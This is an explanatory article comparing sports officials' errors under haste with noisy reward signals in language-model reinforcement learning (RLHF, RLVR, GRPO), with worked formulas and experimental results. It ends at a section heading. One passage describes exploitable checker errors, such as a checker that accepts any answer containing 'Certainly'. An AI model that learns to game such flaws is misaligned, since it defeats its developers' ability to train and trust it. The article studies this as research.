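# Overseer error under time pressure and what it does to learned behavior

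## Overseers, penalties and the two ways a call can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some of its behavior and penalizing the rest. An overseer decides which behavior to reward and which to penalize, and may be a referee, a human rater, a computer program or another model. Overseers make mistakes, and a hurried overseer has less chance to catch them. The agent learns from the mistaken calls as well as the correct ones.

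When a tennis serve lands a centimeter long, the line judge has to call it at once. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) analyzed professional matches in which serves averaged about 150 km/h. At that speed, a ball travels its own width of 67 mm in under two thousandths of a second. If the judge misses the fault and the server wins the point, the server has benefited from a bad serve and has a small reason to aim there again.

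A woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini models for the contractor GlobalLogic also worked under time pressure, though at a slower pace. Her timer for each task shrank from 30 minutes to 15, during which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more, according to the Guardian's reporting in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quoted another GlobalLogic rater who had no idea how the work was being used. The purpose is clearer in Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), which reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. If a rushed rater approves an answer without noticing an invented fact, and a developer trains a model on that rating, the training pushes the model toward similar answers.

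### How a reward changes behavior

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the basic loop with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F and begins by switching the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The rule that links temperatures to actions is called the policy. After each stretch of trial and error, an update to the policy makes actions that led to more reward more likely, and over many rounds the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold. The target affects this process only through the reward, so if a faulty thermometer caused the reward to be given at 75°F, the same procedure would produce a thermostat that holds the room at 75°F.

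In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the prompt takes the place of the room temperature, a whole written answer takes the place of the heater switch, and the reward comes from human judgment. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual procedure in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a language model on about 10,000 examples so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Human raters then compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, the language model answers another batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps training from over-optimizing the score.

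A rater's call affects the model indirectly, through the reward model. One mistake among tens of thousands of comparisons probably does little, but the reward model learns to predict habits that many raters share. Raters also judge answers only against each other, and, as Lambert points out, the answers may all be correct or all wrong.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. If a prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a short program returns 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution against unit tests, which are known pairs of input and output, and commonly returns 1 only if every test passes. These checks are inexpensive because nobody has to read the answers, but that also means errors in the checks can go unnoticed.

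Developers often turn these scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, 64 of them in that work, and the overseer scores each. The algorithm then compares each score r with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, but it limits how far one update can move the policy.

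One wrong call can change the training signal for every answer in a group. If a model writes eight answers to a math problem and three are correct, a faultless checker gives three 1s and five 0s. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If the checker instead rejects one of the correct answers over its notation, that answer's advantage drops to −0.58. The other two correct answers rise to +1.73, and the wrong ones are penalized less, at −0.58. If every answer receives the same score, correctly or not, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The procedure in *DeepSeekMath* goes from scoring to update with no step for contesting a score.

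### False penalties and missed penalties

A false penalty occurs when the overseer punishes acceptable behavior or denies it a reward, as with the rejected math answer. A missed penalty occurs when the overseer lets unacceptable behavior pass, as the judge did with the long serve.

| | Overseer accepts or rewards it | Overseer penalizes it or withholds reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior is truly acceptable | Correct acceptance | False penalty. A judge calls a good serve out; a checker rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" |
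| Behavior is truly unacceptable | Missed penalty. A judge calls a long serve in; unit tests pass a program with a bug | Correct penalty |

The research literature uses other names for these errors, and one of them, "false positive", can mean either error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, uses it for a missed penalty, because the positive verdict there is "this answer is correct". In medicine, a positive verdict means that a problem was found. Almog and colleagues follow the medical usage when they describe radiologists who diagnose pneumonia in a healthy patient. In refereeing, that usage would make a "false positive" a whistle for a foul that nobody committed, which is a false penalty. The terms in the table mean the same thing on a court and in a training run.

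Errors are harder to classify in sport because each call affects two parties. When a baseball umpire calls a strike on a pitch that missed the strike zone, the batter who rightly let it go receives a false penalty, and the pitcher escapes a penalty for a bad pitch. The right label for the error depends on whose behavior and learning we are studying.

Whether something is "truly acceptable" also depends on the standard, and baseball has more than one. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the written rules define the strike zone as a volume over home plate whose top and bottom depend on how the batter stands. The automated system that Major League Baseball adopted for challenges in 2026 uses a flat rectangle 17 inches wide, with its bottom edge at 27% of the batter's height and its top edge at 53.5%. The two definitions will therefore disagree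 on some pitches. The same problem arises in training when a correct final answer rests on flawed reasoning. The response is acceptable if only the answer matters, but Gupta and Joshi note that it becomes a missed penalty once the developer cares about the reasoning.

### Measuring an overseer

The false-penalty rate is the share of acceptable behavior that the overseer penalizes, and the missed-penalty rate is the share of unacceptable behavior that the overseer lets through. Youden's J combines them:

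J = 1 − false-penalty rate − missed-penalty rate

A referee who penalizes 10% of fair tackles and misses 30% of fouls has a J of 0.6. A perfect referee has a J of 1. A referee who flips a coin has a J of 0, and so does one who penalizes every tackle, with a false-penalty rate of 1 and a missed-penalty rate of 0. A referee with a J below 0 penalizes good behavior more often than bad.

J matters to a learner because, when rewards are 1 or 0, it equals the average extra reward for acceptable behavior over unacceptable behavior. Acceptable behavior earns a reward with a probability of one minus the false-penalty rate, and unacceptable behavior earns one with a probability equal to the missed-penalty rate. J is the first probability minus the second.

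J doesn't show which kind of error is more common, though. A referee with the two rates swapped, 30% false penalties and 10% missed ones, still scores 0.6. J also depends on how hard the calls are. The same line judge will score much higher over every bounce in a match than over the roughly 0.7% that land within 20 mm of a line.

Lee and colleagues use signal detection theory to study where baseball umpires' errors come from. An umpire's sensitivity is the ability to tell pitches inside the zone from pitches outside it. The criterion is how much evidence the umpire needs before calling a strike. An umpire who becomes reluctant to call borderline strikes has moved the criterion without seeing the ball any better. To separate sensitivity from criterion, Lee and colleagues estimate where an umpire's calls switch from ball to strike at each edge of the zone, and how sharply they switch.

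Suppose good and bad behavior leave the overseer with impressions that follow two bell curves, centered two standard deviations apart. With the criterion halfway between them, the false-penalty and missed-penalty rates are both 16%, and J is 0.68. If the overseer then requires half a standard deviation more evidence before penalizing, the false-penalty rate falls to 7% and the missed-penalty rate rises to 31%. Sensitivity is unchanged and J falls only to 0.62, but the learner receives a very different mix of errors.

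Rates and criteria do not measure whether a learner can predict the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from patterned ones, which most papers call systematic. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the behavior was truly acceptable. A checker that flips one verdict in five, regardless of what the answer looks like, makes random errors. The chance of a patterned error depends on some feature of the behavior or the situation, as when a checker rejects correct answers that use a particular formatting mark. An exploitable error is a missed penalty that the learner can bring about often enough for training to reinforce the behavior that causes it. One of the paper's checkers accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly", and a model can easily learn to write that word every time. Random errors mostly slow learning,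 while exploitable ones can stall or undo it.

Few errors in sport are random by this strict definition, because officials' mistakes cluster near the line. Baseball may also have an exploitable error in catcher framing, where the way the catcher presents a pitch influences the umpire's call. Time pressure may produce patterns too. A rater who has 15 minutes for every answer has less time per claim when the answer is long, so the rater should be more likely to miss an invented fact in a long answer than in a short one.

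### What sport can and cannot show

Counting both kinds of error requires knowing the correct answer in every case, including undisputed ones, and researchers rarely do. Almog and colleagues contrast tennis with pretrial release decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no researcher can observe whether that person would have come back to court. In tennis, the Hawk-Eye camera system records where the ball landed, regardless of the official's call or whether a player challenged it. The study's main data set covers 474,097 bounces from 698 matches, some of them played before players could challenge calls. Baseball has even more tracking data, with more than 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026, compared with 8,447 challenges in the 2026 season. The challenges alone would be a biased sample, since players pick the calls they believe are wrong.

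Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 mm, so it is uncertain whether the very closest balls were in or out. The location data also did not include the official's first call, so Almog and colleagues inferred it from how the point continued and from records of challenges, and checked their method against match videos. Even so, few other settings offer so many quick decisions with an independent record of the right answer.

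Sports officials decide in about a second, so sport is a good place to study the effects of haste, though perhaps not all of them. A line judge is limited by eyesight, while a rater with a timer runs out of time to look things up, and these two kinds of hurry may not produce the same errors.

Sport is a weaker guide to the learner, because athletes understand the rules and plan around them. When a judge wrongly calls a shot out, the player often knows it was good and can keep hitting it. A GRPO update lowers the probability of the rejected answer by the same amount whether or not the rejection was deserved. Some language models can reason about how a checker will grade them, but the update works just as well on models that can't.

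Athletes also have opponents. In tennis, a false penalty hurts the player who hit the ball and a missed penalty hurts the opponent, so either error gives someone on court a motive to object. Since 2006, many tournaments have let players do so through a limited number of challenges. A model in training usually has no opponent to object when a checker rewards a wrong answer. Within the group of answers to the same prompt, the error lowers only the advantage of the other answers, which the same model also wrote.

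## How often referees err and what haste adds

Football referees make about 137 observable decisions in an international match (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022, *The effect of the video assistant referee (VAR) on referees' decisions*). Estimates of the share they get wrong range from under 2% to about half. Much of that range comes from differences in which decisions researchers counted and how they decided what the correct call was.

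The lowest estimate comes from a study of 11 Norwegian referees, who got only six foul decisions wrong between them, or 1.7%. McEwan, Unnithan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making accuracy of soccer referees*, cite that study and could not explain why the rate was so low. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster, more accurate, more confident?*, list earlier studies of foul decisions in which accuracy ranged from 50% to 93.1%. One of these, a video analysis of the 2002 World Cup, found that referees made the correct decision on 60% of fouls involving contact between players. For all decisions by referees and their assistants, Tamir and Bar-eli (2021), in *The Moral Gatekeeper*, cite error rates of 17 to 25% from several countries. At 137 decisions a match, that would mean 23 to 34 mistakes.

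Referees appear more accurate in evaluations of video review. Zhang and colleagues cite accuracy of 92.1% without video help across 13 men's national leagues, and 95.6% at the 2018 men's World Cup. But video review covers only goals, penalty kicks, direct red cards and mistaken identity, so these figures are probably a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary fouls in midfield.

No tracking system can determine whether a tackle was a foul, so researchers normally count a decision as correct if it matches the view of an expert panel. They often keep only the incidents on which the whole panel agreed, which removes the most ambiguous cases. Even so, a test made up almost entirely of possible fouls is likely to be harder than a match, where many decisions are obvious.

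Baseball has cameras that locate every pitch, but the error rate depends on the definition of a correct call. *MLB Umpire Accuracy Factors* (2024), a University of North Carolina project, counted 358,481 ball-strike calls and found 92.6% of them correct. CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires* (2025) reported that just over 88% of calls were correct early in the 2025 season, the best start since the current tracking system arrived in 2015. The figure for 2016 was under 84%. If 88% was a record, no earlier season can have reached 92.6% on the same measure, so the two sources probably treat borderline pitches differently. An older estimate in *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* is that umpires get 14.4% of calls wrong.

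All of these rates include pitches that nobody could misjudge. Lee and colleagues separately examined pitches within three inches of one edge of the strike zone and well away from the corners, about a fifth of all called pitches. From 2015 to 2025, umpires got between 26% and 28% of these wrong, depending on the type of pitch. The errors were also lopsided. For the four-seam fastball, the most common pitch, umpires called a strike on 42% of the close pitches that missed the zone and a ball on 15% of those that hit it. From the pitcher's side, these are the missed-penalty and false-penalty rates, and they give a J of 0.43.

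These rates probably overstate how often umpires misjudged the ball's location, because Lee and colleagues measured every season against the 2026 strike zone. Some of the pitches they counted as missed calls were strikes by the custom of the time.

Basketball officials also tend to call too few fouls. Tamir and Bar-eli describe research, mainly on basketball, in which referees called fewer fouls than experts thought the play deserved, so missed fouls must have outnumbered false ones. Football's assistant referees get one or two offside calls in ten wrong, and they too fail to raise the flag more often than they raise it by mistake.

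### The trade between speed and accuracy

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model. Take a referee deciding whether a tackle was a foul. The model treats the referee's evidence as a running total that starts at zero, rises with each sign of a foul and falls with each sign of a fair tackle. The referee calls a foul when the total reaches an upper bound, +a, and lets play continue when it reaches a lower bound, −a. On average the total moves toward the correct answer at a rate v, the drift. Random noise of size s also pushes it up and down, and sometimes carries it to the wrong bound first. When both answers have the same bound:

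accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The time here covers only the weighing of evidence, not the time taken to see the tackle and blow the whistle. A referee in a hurry can save time by lowering the bound, or settling for less evidence. Suppose v and s are both 1, in arbitrary units. With the bound at 1, the average decision takes 0.76 units of time and the referee errs on 12% of tackles. Halving the bound to 0.5 cuts the average time to 0.23 and raises the error rate to 27%.

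A difficult tackle can produce the same error rate without haste. If the bound stays at 1 and the drift falls to 0.5 because the referee's view is poor, the error rate is again 27%, but the average decision now takes 0.92. We therefore can't tell from the error rate alone whether the referee rushed or the case was hard. Researchers also need to measure decision times or control how long the referee has.

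Haste also makes a prior leaning more powerful. A referee who expects a foul from a certain player may begin with the total at some point z above zero. The chance of calling a foul is then:

(1 − exp(−2v(a + z)/s²)) / (1 − exp(−4av/s²))

where v is positive for a real foul and negative for a fair tackle. The table gives the results with a head start of 0.25 and without one.

| Bound (a) | Head start toward "foul" (z) | Missed-penalty rate | False-penalty rate | J |
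|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12% | 12% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 6% | 21% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 27% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 10% | 54% | 0.35 |

With the higher bound, the head start covers a quarter of the distance to a foul call, and later evidence can often correct it. With the lower bound, it covers half the distance, and the hurried referee then penalizes more than half of this player's fair tackles while missing only a tenth of the real fouls.

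More time reduces the effect of a head start but increases the effect of a bias in how the referee reads the evidence. When a tackle is so ambiguous that the evidence points neither way, the drift is zero, and a referee with the same head start calls a foul 75% of the time with the low bound and about 63% with the high one. If a referee judging that tackle starts at zero but reads each new piece of evidence a little toward a foul, which adds 0.25 to the drift, the share of foul calls rises with more time, from 56% with the low bound to 62% with the high one, because the skewed readings add up.

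The model also assumes that evidence keeps arriving for as long as the judge waits. According to Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, a fastball takes about 450 milliseconds to reach home plate and is above it for about 10 milliseconds. An umpire who hesitates after the pitch can rely only on memory, whereas a rater can reread a written answer.

### Testing the account on real officials

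Wang and colleagues came closest to varying haste directly. They recruited 30 expert referees, with an average of nine years in professional matches, and 30 novices, mostly students with a year or two in amateur football. Each watched 90 short clips from the 2018 World Cup and decided whether the incident deserved a yellow card. For half of the clips, they had two seconds to answer after the clip ended. The other half ran at double speed, and they had only half a second to answer.

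Novices' accuracy fell from 69.0% to 64.3% when they were hurried. Their sensitivity, the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations, fell from 1.81 to 1.33. Experts were 83.5% accurate with more time and 85.1% with less, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In *Faster, more accurate, more confident?* the experts rated their confidence at 8.9 out of 10 when hurried and 8.3 when they had more time, while the novices became less confident when hurried.

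The novices' result fits a lowered bound, but it could equally reflect lower drift, since a clip at double speed is harder to see. The two conditions also used different clips, and one set may have been harder, though that alone would not easily explain why only the novices got worse. Perhaps the experts had usually decided within half a second, so the deadline did not affect them. The correct answers were also somewhat uncertain, because the "yellow card" clips were those that experienced referees had given only a 50 to 75% chance of deserving one.

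Experience doesn't always prevent errors. *The impact of time pressure on decision-making and visual search characteristics*, a study of college basketball players, found that time pressure made both experts and novices answer faster and less accurately. In baseball, researchers at Boston University found that the ten most accurate umpires averaged 2.7 years of experience and the ten least accurate averaged 20.6, though this compares only the extremes. Flannagan and colleagues found no link between an umpire's age and consistency in 2008, when tracking began, but younger umpires improved faster once the league started training umpires on the tracking data.

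Baseball's pitch clock shortens the wait between pitches but leaves the flight of the ball unchanged, so umpires have as long as before to judge each pitch. theScore's *Home plate umpires are getting better. Will that hold off the robots?* reported that ball-strike calls were improving in the same season that the clock quickened the pace of play, but this is weak evidence of how haste affects umpires' calls.

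Slow motion gives referees more time, but it also changes the evidence they see. In an experiment with 88 elite referees, each incident lasted about 3 seconds in real time and 12 in slow motion, according to BioMed Central's *When real-time looks more benign* (2018). *Slow motion playback makes football referees harsher* (2018), a news summary of the experiment, puts their accuracy in deciding whether there had been a foul at 61% in real time and 63% in slow motion, with no significant difference. Only 4 of the 60 incidents were fair play, so most of the errors must have been missed fouls. The referees did punish players more severely in slow motion, which looks more like a bias in how they read the evidence than an initial leaning that more time would correct.

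Some errors come from a failure to look at the right place. In *Visual search behaviors of association football referees*, Spitz, Put and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of 20 elite and 19 lower-level Belgian referees as they watched 20 staged incidents. For every wrong decision, the researchers checked how long the referee had looked at the point of contact during the two seconds around it. They counted less than one second as a failure of perception. If the referee had looked for longer, they attributed the error to classification, meaning that the referee probably saw the contact but misapplied the rules.

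In open play, elite referees made classification errors on 42% of incidents and perception errors on 12%. At corner kicks, with 13 or 14 players in front of the goal, each kind of error occurred in 20% of incidents. Lower-level referees made somewhat more errors of both kinds. The one-second threshold is arbitrary, as Spitz and colleagues concede, and a person can look at something without taking it in. But most of the elite referees' errors in open play happened after a long look at the right spot, so a longer look alone would probably not have prevented them.

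Decision times in a newer eye-tracking experiment are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the drift-diffusion model. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual search behavior and decision-making in expert and less-experienced football referees*, showed 30 clips to 15 national-level referees and 15 from the lowest grade. Both groups chose the right restart, such as a free kick or no foul, on every handball clip. When two players contested the ball, the national-level referees were right 50% of the time and the others 47%. Those clips should have taken the longest to answer if they were hard because the evidence built up slowly. Yet the national-level referees took 1.48 seconds on average to answer them, compared with 1.94 seconds for deliberate "tactical" fouls, where they were right 65% of the time.

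The referees did not know which type of clip was coming, so they could not have lowered their bound in advance for contested balls. More likely, many of these clips gave a clear impression that differed from the official ruling. More time would do little to prevent that kind of error, but better training on the rule might help. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the more experienced national-level referees decided on a card for contested balls in 2.67 seconds, a second faster than the others. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

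Physical effort might also impair a referee's decisions by taking attention away from the incident. McEwan and colleagues had 13 Scottish referees run on a treadmill at changing speeds and showed each of them ten possible fouls. The referees got 31 of the 130 decisions wrong. Errors were more common when a referee had run at 250 meters a minute or more in the previous ten seconds, with an odds ratio of 3.84. At that ratio, a referee who would otherwise get 20% of decisions wrong would get about 49% wrong, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 28% to 71%.

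Referees also made more errors when their heart rate had been at least 90% of maximum over the last ten seconds, but the average over the last minute made no difference. This suggests a brief effect that doesn't show up in longer averages. The evidence is thin because McEwan and colleagues ran ten such tests, five of them significant, on 31 errors and treated repeated decisions by the same referee as independent.

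Other studies found no link between exertion and accuracy. *Influence of physical and psychological stress on decision-making performance of soccer referees* tested 25 referees on a treadmill, and McEwan and colleagues report that the referees' decisions were no worse at 60% or 80% of maximum oxygen uptake. Studies of seven football referees over 15-minute periods and of rugby league referees over 10-minute periods also found no link. Among Australian Football umpires, errors rose with running speed over the last 5 seconds but not over periods of 30 seconds or more. The null results don't rule out a short-lived effect, since most of these studies used steady running or averaged exertion over long periods. Even if the effect is real, it concerns tired officials rather than hurried ones. In the model, exertion would lower the drift but would not necessarily change the bound.

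### Leaning toward one side

If officials' biases work like the head start in the table, haste should make them worse. The experiment by Wang and colleagues offers one check. If hurried referees had fallen back on a habit of withholding cards, they would have become less accurate on incidents that deserved a card and more accurate on the rest, or at least their accuracy would have fallen more on one type than on the other. The researchers found no significant sign of this (p = 0.52). With 60 participants they could have missed a small shift, but the novices seem to have become worse at telling the incidents apart without becoming noticeably harsher or more lenient.

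Studies of the best-known biases have compared home with away teams, or famous players with unknown ones, but have not varied how long the official has to decide. None of the biases described below has been shown to grow under time pressure.

Home advantage has the most evidence. Flannagan and colleagues fitted a model of the strike zone to 3.0 million calls by 121 umpires from 2008 to 2015. Umpires gave home pitchers a zone about 0.2 inches larger than they gave visiting pitchers. If the extra width is split evenly between the two sides, each edge moves by 0.1 inches. At the rate Lee and colleagues found calls to change near an edge, a pitch with an even chance of being called a strike for a visiting pitcher would have a 52 or 53% chance for a home pitcher.

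This small bias stayed roughly constant for eight years while umpires became about a third more consistent. Flannagan and colleagues conclude that it probably arises when umpires decide, after they have seen the pitch. If the bias were a fixed head start in the drift-diffusion model, the shift in the edge of the zone should have shrunk by about a quarter as umpires improved. A constant shift looks more like a different standard for home pitchers, which extra time would not remove, but the yearly estimates may be too imprecise to distinguish the two explanations.

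In football the gap appears larger. Gasparetto and Loktionov (2023), in *Does the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) mitigate referee bias on professional football?*, studied 2,279 matches in Brazil's top division. In the three seasons before video review, visiting teams averaged 2.55 yellow cards a match and home teams 2.16. Visitors also received more red cards, 0.22 against 0.14, and fewer penalty kicks, 0.08 against 0.12. These raw counts can mislead, because a visiting team that spends more time defending may commit more fouls.

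A study of Germany's Bundesliga in 2000–01, which Gasparetto and Loktionov also describe, avoids that problem by measuring the share of deserved penalty kicks that referees gave. Home teams received 81% of theirs and visitors 51%, which means referees missed 19% of these fouls when the visiting team committed them and 49% when the home team did. A defender who learned from those calls would have far less reason to be careful at home. In England, an analysis of 5,244 matches found that referees favored the home side on penalties, but later work on newer data did not confirm this.

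Crowds are a plausible cause. In one experiment summarized by Gasparetto and Loktionov, some referees judged match incidents with crowd noise and others judged them in silence. Those who heard the crowd agreed more often with the match referee and were more favorable to the home team. In stadium studies, referees were also less likely to award doubtful penalties where a running track separated the fans from the field. The sound experiment is better evidence for a causal effect because both groups watched the same incidents. It shows that noise can sway a decision, but it doesn't show that noise matters more when the referee has less time.

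The count in baseball affects calls differently. Lee and colleagues found that umpires' strike zone was widest at three balls and no strikes, when one more ball sends the batter to first base, and tightest at no balls and two strikes, when one more strike puts the batter out. In both cases, umpires were less likely to make the call that would end the batter's turn. Flannagan and colleagues found that some of these differences shrank between 2008 and 2015, but most persisted.

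Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. One explanation is that umpires dislike making decisive calls. Another, which Flannagan and colleagues also cite, is that the habit makes umpires more accurate overall. Pitchers who are one ball away from a walk presumably aim for the zone, while those with two strikes and no balls can miss it with little harm, so an unsure umpire is more likely to be right by guessing strike in the first case and ball in the second.

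The head start in the earlier table shows how reasonable this can be. If 62% of a player's doubtful tackles really were fouls, a hurried referee with a head start of 0.25 would misjudge 27% of them, the same share as a referee with no head start, but would decide in 0.17 units of time instead of 0.23. However, this referee would penalize 54% of the fair tackles. A sensible shortcut for an overseer in a hurry can therefore turn evenly spread errors into patterned ones.

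Reluctance to make a decisive call has clearer support outside baseball. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* reports that assistant referees tend to keep the flag down when they are in doubt about offside. Tamir and Bar-eli describe a study of four decades of German league football in which referees seemed to balance penalties between the teams. In most matches with two or more penalty kicks, both teams received the same number, as if referees needed a stronger case to give a team its second. College basketball referees in the United States likewise called more fouls against the team that had fewer. These patterns are weaker evidence than an experiment because they might partly reflect how teams play after a call goes against them.

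A player's or team's reputation can change a call even when the behavior is identical. Tamir and Bar-eli describe an experiment in which 38 football referees watched the same clips of a team in blue. Half of the instruction sheets said the team was considered aggressive. Both groups called about the same number of fouls, but the referees who had read the remark showed more yellow and red cards. They apparently judged the fouls more serious, rather than noticing more of them.

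Baseball umpires have also treated established players differently. Lee and colleagues grouped players by their number of All-Star selections. In the seasons before 2026, umpires generally gave the most decorated batters a smaller strike zone and the most decorated pitchers a larger one, although some of the groups overlapped. Unlike the experiment with the blue team, this comparison can't isolate the effect of reputation, because All-Stars also differ from other players in skill and style.

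The evidence is mixed on whether umpires favor pitchers of their own race. Flannagan and colleagues, who did not test for racial bias themselves, cite one study in which umpires called a larger strike zone for pitchers of their own race and two that found no robust effect. According to the first study, the bias disappeared when the league monitored umpires' performance. All three studies used records from the same pitch-tracking system, so the disagreement probably comes from the seasons they covered and how they analyzed the calls.

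## What a learner does with random errors

In the drift-diffusion example, haste raised the referee's error rate from 12% to 27% and lowered J from 0.76 to 0.46. How much this harms a learner depends first on whether the errors are random or patterned, with random errors doing less harm.

Let r be the true reward, 1 for acceptable behavior and 0 for unacceptable behavior. Since J is the average extra reward for acceptable behavior, one formula covers both cases:

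average observed reward = missed-penalty rate + J × r

The earlier referee had a 10% rate of false penalties and a 30% rate of missed ones, for a J of 0.6. An overseer with these rates gives bad answers an average reward of 0.3 and good answers 0.9. Both averages include the 0.3, so it cancels out when training compares answers, as GRPO does by subtracting the group mean. The remaining gap is 0.6, compared with 1 for a faultless overseer, so the learning signal shrinks to 60%.

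The same holds for methods that work only some of the time. A method that is right 70% of the time earns 0.72 on average from this overseer, and one that is right half the time earns 0.60. The overseer's errors shrink the true gap of 0.20 to 0.12, but the better method still earns more. This is true whenever J is above 0. When J is 0 the two methods earn the same, and when J is negative the worse one earns more.

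A smaller gap is also harder to detect, because individual rewards vary about as much as before. The number of calls needed to tell two methods apart grows roughly as 1/J², so a J of 0.6 requires about 2.8 times as many calls as a J of 1. In the drift-diffusion example, a learner needs 2.7 times as many calls from the hurried referee, but that referee makes 3.3 times as many in the same time, so the learner would do slightly better with him. This comparison ignores the time it takes to watch each tackle, and it holds only for random errors, because extra calls repeat any mistakes that follow a pattern.

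### From one update to a whole training run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when GRPO applies such rewards over and over. For a single problem, let p be the share of the model's answers that are bad. The average advantage of good answers over bad ones is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The share of bad answers then changes at the rate:

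dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because GRPO can compare good and bad answers only if the model produces both, and once because the same update changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1.

Every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, the share of bad answers falls toward zero. If J is 0, the share has no tendency to rise or fall. If J is below 0, it rises until the model gives only bad answers. Random errors that leave J positive therefore change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. The exception is a model that never produces a good answer. Its p is 1, so the rate of change is zero and it can't improve even with a perfect overseer.

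The equation describes the average effect of many small updates, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. To test it, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdict on each answer, and the researchers flipped verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run, then tested the model on 594 other problems. Before training, it solved 12.8% of them on the first attempt.

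| J | Missed-penalty rate | False-penalty rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the speed doesn't match in the last one. With a J of −0.1, the share of bad answers should change at most about a tenth as fast as with a perfect checker, yet the model lost nearly all its ability in the same number of updates. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers that ran past the length limit and scored zero, which would have lowered J further.

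The noisy runs with a positive J were also still behind the clean run when training stopped. This is consistent with slower learning, but the experiment was too short to show whether they would have caught up.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that missed penalties harm learning more than false ones. The start of training explains this better than the end, where Rad and colleagues look for the cause. Their formulas for the end of training predict the opposite result, because the last bad answers should disappear faster when there are no false penalties. At the start, when the model is right 12.8% of the time, every reward from the checker with only false penalties marks a good answer. With the checker that has only missed penalties, only about one rewarded answer in six is good. For groups of eight answers, as in this experiment, the first checker should push the model toward good answers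 about 25% harder. The second checker should push harder on problems that the model solves more than half the time, so missed penalties may be the more harmful error mainly on hard problems.

### How much noise training has survived

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for all 16 answers to a problem. Inverting the results for 20% of these groups of answers gives a J of 0.6, as in the worked example.

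Late in training, the clean runs passed an average of 89.0% of the tests on 90 other problems. The noisy runs stayed within one point of that at error rates up to 20%, and fell about two points below it at 30%. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. When runs are compared by their best scores, the drop was 8.3 points at an error rate of 40% and 30.1 points at 50%.

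Even at 50% noise, where J is 0, the best scores averaged 59.9%, compared with 48.7% for the untrained model. Plesner and colleagues had left one part of the reward intact, a penalty for answers whose code was not in the required format. The model could still learn the format from that penalty, so better formatting may also explain some of the improvement in the other noisy runs.

They then tried 25 combinations of false-penalty and missed-penalty rates, each between 5% and 50%. Scores ranged from 90.6% down to 78.1%, with the lowest when both rates were 50%. These results can't show which error does more harm because of how the errors were introduced. For each group, the program decided at random whether to reject all passing results and, separately, whether to accept all failing ones. If it did only one, every answer got the same score and the model learned nothing from the group. If it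 did both, the scores were inverted.

With error rates of 10% and 30%, 63% of groups keep their correct scores, 34% become useless and 3% are inverted, whichever error has the higher rate. Swapping the rates should therefore change the result only by chance. In the experiment, the results differed by up to 2.6 points, which gives some idea of how much a single run can vary.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found similar tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. At 50%, training failed, as expected when J is 0.

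J does not explain their other result. Gupta and Joshi report that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was then 0.4, twice its value for the Qwen model with 40% flipped. Lv and colleagues note that Llama learned poorly even from clean rewards, and they limit their claim of robustness to models that already reason well.

### What makes random errors more costly

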